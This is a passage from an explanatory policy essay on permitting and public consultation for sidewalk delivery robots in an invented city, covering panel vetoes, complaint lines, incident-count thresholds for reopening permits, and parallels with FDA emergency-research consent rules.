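The panel's advisers therefore get the company's incident logs from every city where it operates, the complaints those cities received, and a count of how often remote staff had to take over. The engineer can see trade secrets after signing a confidentiality agreement, as a party to a utility case would. Video of passers-by stays private unless it shows an incident, because they are bystanders too. The panel should also spend an hour watching a robot meet a wheelchair on the narrowest sidewalk in the proposed area, since it may learn more there than from any of the documents.

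### What the panel can block

Most panels only advise. A full veto would let 13 of the panel's 24 members decide for 400,000 people, which is hard to defend when nobody elected them. The invented city chooses a middle option, in which a vote against the permit by at least 16 members stands unless the council overrides it in a public vote and gives written reasons.

The two-thirds requirement is there because a small panel's vote can differ from the city's opinion by chance. Even if all 24 seats were filled at random, a city split exactly down the middle would produce a vote of 15–9 or something more lopsided about 31% of the time. A vote of 16–8 or more would still occur about 15% of the time. The council should pay at least as much attention to the panel's reasons as to its vote.

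Neighbourhoods can also refuse the later expansion. Hoodline reports that Chicago Alderman Daniel La Spata refused to let the robots spread further in his ward after a community meeting and a survey. Local refusals are a serious problem for robotaxis that cross several towns in one trip, but they matter much less for robots that deliver within a small radius of a restaurant. Better-organised neighbourhoods might still push the robots into others, so the city also needs a cap. Los Angeles allows a company to base at most 75 robots in any one neighbourhood council area.

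Before the panel meets, the company writes down its plan, so that later changes are visible. Members may object on any ground, including that the city doesn't need delivery robots. An objection of that kind would not have counted as a valid protest against Waymo's expansion in California. City staff then have 30 days to accept or reject each recommendation in writing, with a reason.

Suppose the panel votes 17–7 to allow the first 50 robots on three conditions. The robots must stay off sidewalks with less than five feet of clear width. The company must collect a stalled robot within 15 minutes. (San José's draft rules ask for "a reasonable amount of time", which is hard to enforce.) An employee must walk beside every robot. The council accepts the first two conditions and rejects the third, because paying someone to walk beside each robot would defeat the purpose of using robots. The panel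 may dislike that answer, but it can respond to the council's reason.

### A complaint channel that works without an app

Most people won't know which company owns the robot in front of them. Los Angeles requires each robot to carry a unique number, a toll-free phone number, an email address and a sign in raised letters and Braille, so that blind people can report it too. Chicago has added a robot category to 311, its phone line for city services, according to Popular Science. The invented city does both, and sends every complaint to its own staff as well as to the company.

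The city also has to decide what to count. Chicago's permits require companies to report injuries, according to CBS News. At the end of August 2026, a group of robots left their station together and clogged a Chicago sidewalk, which the company blamed on a "deployment error" (ABC7 San Francisco, *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'*, 2026). Nobody reported an injury, so an injury count would not have included the incident. The invented city counts any contact with a person or property, and any case in which a robot forces someone off the sidewalk or blocks their way. Each month it publishes the total, the miles travelled and how long the company took to respond.

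Karine Gentelet makes the general case for such channels in *Needed*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. She argues that AI rules prepare for harms that officials anticipate but lack an early warning system for what citizens experience. Smashed bus shelters, for example, are a harm that few people writing a permit in 2022 would have anticipated.

### When the count reopens the permit

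The city needs an estimate of how many incidents to expect. If Chicago's "handful" means five, the companies there reported one for every 6,000 miles. If 200 robots each travel two miles a day, they cover 12,000 miles in a month, so the city might expect about two incidents a month. This estimate is rough, and the city's own phone line will probably record more incidents than the companies did. The city should therefore reset the threshold after the first stage, using reports from the same phone line. Otherwise the count will look high even if the robots are no worse than expected.

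If the settled figure for the full fleet is two incidents a month, some months will still be worse than others by chance. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for such counts, gives the odds if incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate. A rule that reopens the permit after six or more incidents in a month would give a false alarm in 1.7% of months. If the true rate doubled to four, the rule would trigger in about 21% of months.

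This alarm would take almost five months on average to detect the doubling, and by then there would have been about nine more incidents than expected. A threshold of five is quicker but gives a false alarm in nearly half of all years.

| The permit reopens at | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance of catching a doubled rate within three months |
|---|---|---|
| 5 incidents in a month | 48% | 75% |
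| 6 incidents in a month | 18% | 52% |
| 12 incidents in a quarter | 8% | 54% |

The quarterly rule catches a doubling of the rate about as often as the rule of six, with fewer than half the false alarms. But it can't flag a sudden failure, such as a bad software update that raises the rate fivefold, until the quarter ends. The rule of six would catch that failure in 93% of months. The city uses both rules and accepts a false alarm in up to about one year in four.

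How much that matters depends on what an alarm does. In the invented city, an alarm freezes the size of the fleet and requires the council to hold a public review within 30 days, then decide in writing whether to keep, change or withdraw the permit. It doesn't take every robot off the street, because that would give the company good reason to fight each report. A single serious injury triggers the same review and also suspends the robots in that neighbourhood, since nobody should have to wait for six serious injuries before the city acts.

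Incidents can also cluster more than the formula assumes. Snow may cause ten in a week, and an angry social media post can double complaints overnight. An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and the review may find nothing wrong.

Los Angeles can change or end a permit at any time, and the company then has ten business days to remove its robots. Fremont's permit for a larger DoorDash robot also lets staff pull the robots from service, according to Hoodline (2026). Neither city has to use these strong powers when residents complain, and a reopening rule creates that duty.

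An expiry date does something similar. Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the council acts. The invented city's permit lasts a year, so the company has to apply again. Companies fix some problems unprompted. GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from 'edge cases,' scientists say* reports that after the bus shelter crashes, Serve Robotics changed its software to slow its robots near shelters. Reviewers can check whether the fix worked.

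### The rule for emergency medical research

Since 1996, American hospitals have had a procedure for testing emergency treatments on people without their consent. Some of these treatments can be tested only on patients who are unconscious or too ill to agree. eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives the text of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule for such trials, 21 CFR 50.24. An institutional review board, the ethics committee that approves research on people, can allow a trial only if the patients' lives are in danger, existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory, and the patients could benefit directly. The researchers must also take several other steps.

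1. They consult representatives of the communities where the trial will run and from which the patients will come.
2. They publish the plan, its risks and its expected benefits before they start.
3. They set up an independent committee to monitor the data.
4. They try to reach a relative in time to object, and tell each patient or family as soon as possible that they can leave the trial.
5. They publish the results afterwards.

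Delivery robots would fail the board's test, because nobody's life depends on them and most pedestrians gain nothing from them. The rule therefore can't justify exposing pedestrians, but its protections are a useful checklist. Under one of them, a board that refuses a trial must give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must pass them to the FDA and to any other board considering much the same trial. A robot company that one city has refused should likewise have to show the reasons to the next city it applies to.

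There is less evidence that consultation has changed the trials themselves. *Community consultation and public disclosure for the Randomized Trial of Sedative Choice* (Lewis, Israel and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually thorough effort for a trial comparing two common sedatives in 2,365 patients at six hospitals. The researchers surveyed 789 people in waiting rooms, held nine town halls and ran nine small sessions with paid participants. About 92% of those surveyed agreed with running the trial without consent or were indifferent. Anyone who objected could ask for a medical bracelet that would keep them out of the trial, an option pedestrians don't have.

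The feedback led the researchers to revise documents for patients, the way they described the trial, and staff training. These improvements affected how staff dealt with patients more than what the trial did to them. Both drugs were already in everyday use, so there may have been little else to object to. The researchers also didn't track how many changes they made or who prompted them.

*Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) reviewed surveys of 42,448 people for 27 trials. Black people made up 16.7% of those surveyed in the United States and 29.3% of the patients enrolled there. Men made up 42.9% of those surveyed and 65.6% of those enrolled. Groups with more Black people or more men tended to be less supportive, so the surveys probably overstated approval among the people most likely to end up in a trial.

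Answers also depended heavily on the wording. About 86% accepted a trial in their community, but only 58% accepted the principle of enrolling people without consent. A robot company could choose the question likely to get more approval, so the invented city's panel writes its own survey questions. Feldman and colleagues urged the FDA to require records of whether and how researchers changed their plans in response to the public.

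Consultation may deter researchers from planning studies they fear the public would reject. *Clinical research without consent in adults in the emergency setting*, a 2008 review, mentions this assumption, which is plausible but very hard to check because no record would show the effect. *The ethical value of consulting community members in non-emergency trials* recommends consulting early enough that researchers could still modify the study or drop the plan to proceed without consent. Such changes are much less likely once a hospital has its funding and staff in place or a company has shipped its robots.

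### How to tell that a process is failing

| Failure | Sign | What the invented city does |
|---|---|---|
| Late timing | The company has already announced a launch date, or its robots are running | Bans robots without a permit before any company applies |
| Narrow grounds | Reply after reply tells people that their concern is outside the scope | Accepts any objection, including to having robots at all |
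| Unpaid experts | The only engineer in the room works for the company, and the same two volunteers speak for every disabled resident | Pays for advisers whom the panel chooses |
| Organised supporters | Letters share the same phrases, or come from groups that the company funds | Asks every speaker about payments and business links, and doesn't count letters as votes |
| No power to refuse | Nobody can explain what happens if the answer is no | Lets a two-thirds refusal stand unless the council overrides it in public |

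These signs can mislead. Some disabled people will want the robots, since San José's officials expect automated deliveries to help people with limited mobility get food and medicine. Their support is still genuine if an organisation coordinated it. Opponents organise too, and more than 3,600 people had signed the Chicago petition by the time Popular Science covered it. The question about payments and links should therefore apply to both sides.

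The last failure is the most serious, because a company that can't be refused has little reason to change its plans. Before spending any money, the organiser should ask the council what it will do if the panel says no. If the council can't answer, the organiser should call the exercise a consultation and make it much shorter.

### Cost and delay

The invented city spends about $97,000: $8,000 on invitation letters, $19,200 on panel members, $30,000 on the two advisers, $15,000 on disability organisations' time, and $25,000 on a facilitator, interpreters, transport and a room. These figures are guesses, but they are probably about the right size. Los Angeles charges a company with more than 50 robots $20,000 a year, which would cover about a fifth of the total. If each of the 200 robots made five deliveries a day, the process would cost about 27 cents per delivery in the first full year. Lewis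 and colleagues put the cost of their consultation and publicity at about $18,800 per hospital, excluding the coordinating centre's work.

The process takes about 20 weeks before the council votes, and the six-month trial delays the full fleet further. If the robots are as useful as the company believes, the city loses some of that benefit by waiting. Culver City Crossroads' *City Approves Pilot Program for Delivery Robots* (2026) reports that a Coco Robotics representative told Culver City's council it makes no sense to use a two-ton car to deliver a one-pound burrito. At five deliveries per robot a day, people would carry 140,000 orders some other way during the 20 weeks, many of them in cars, which also injure pedestrians.

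A sceptic could also say that this is far too much process for slow delivery robots. The city can remove them in two weeks if they turn out badly, whereas it would have a data centre for decades. That is a good reason to keep the first stage small and quick and to put more of the effort into handling complaints and reopening the decision. The argument is weaker once 200 robots are operating, because restaurants and customers will depend on them and a council will hesitate to remove them.

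The fee should therefore depend on the size of the fleet. At the same rate, a company that wanted ten robots would pay about $4,900. That would cover one paid session with a dozen disabled residents and a sign with a phone number on each robot. The permit could still expire after a year.
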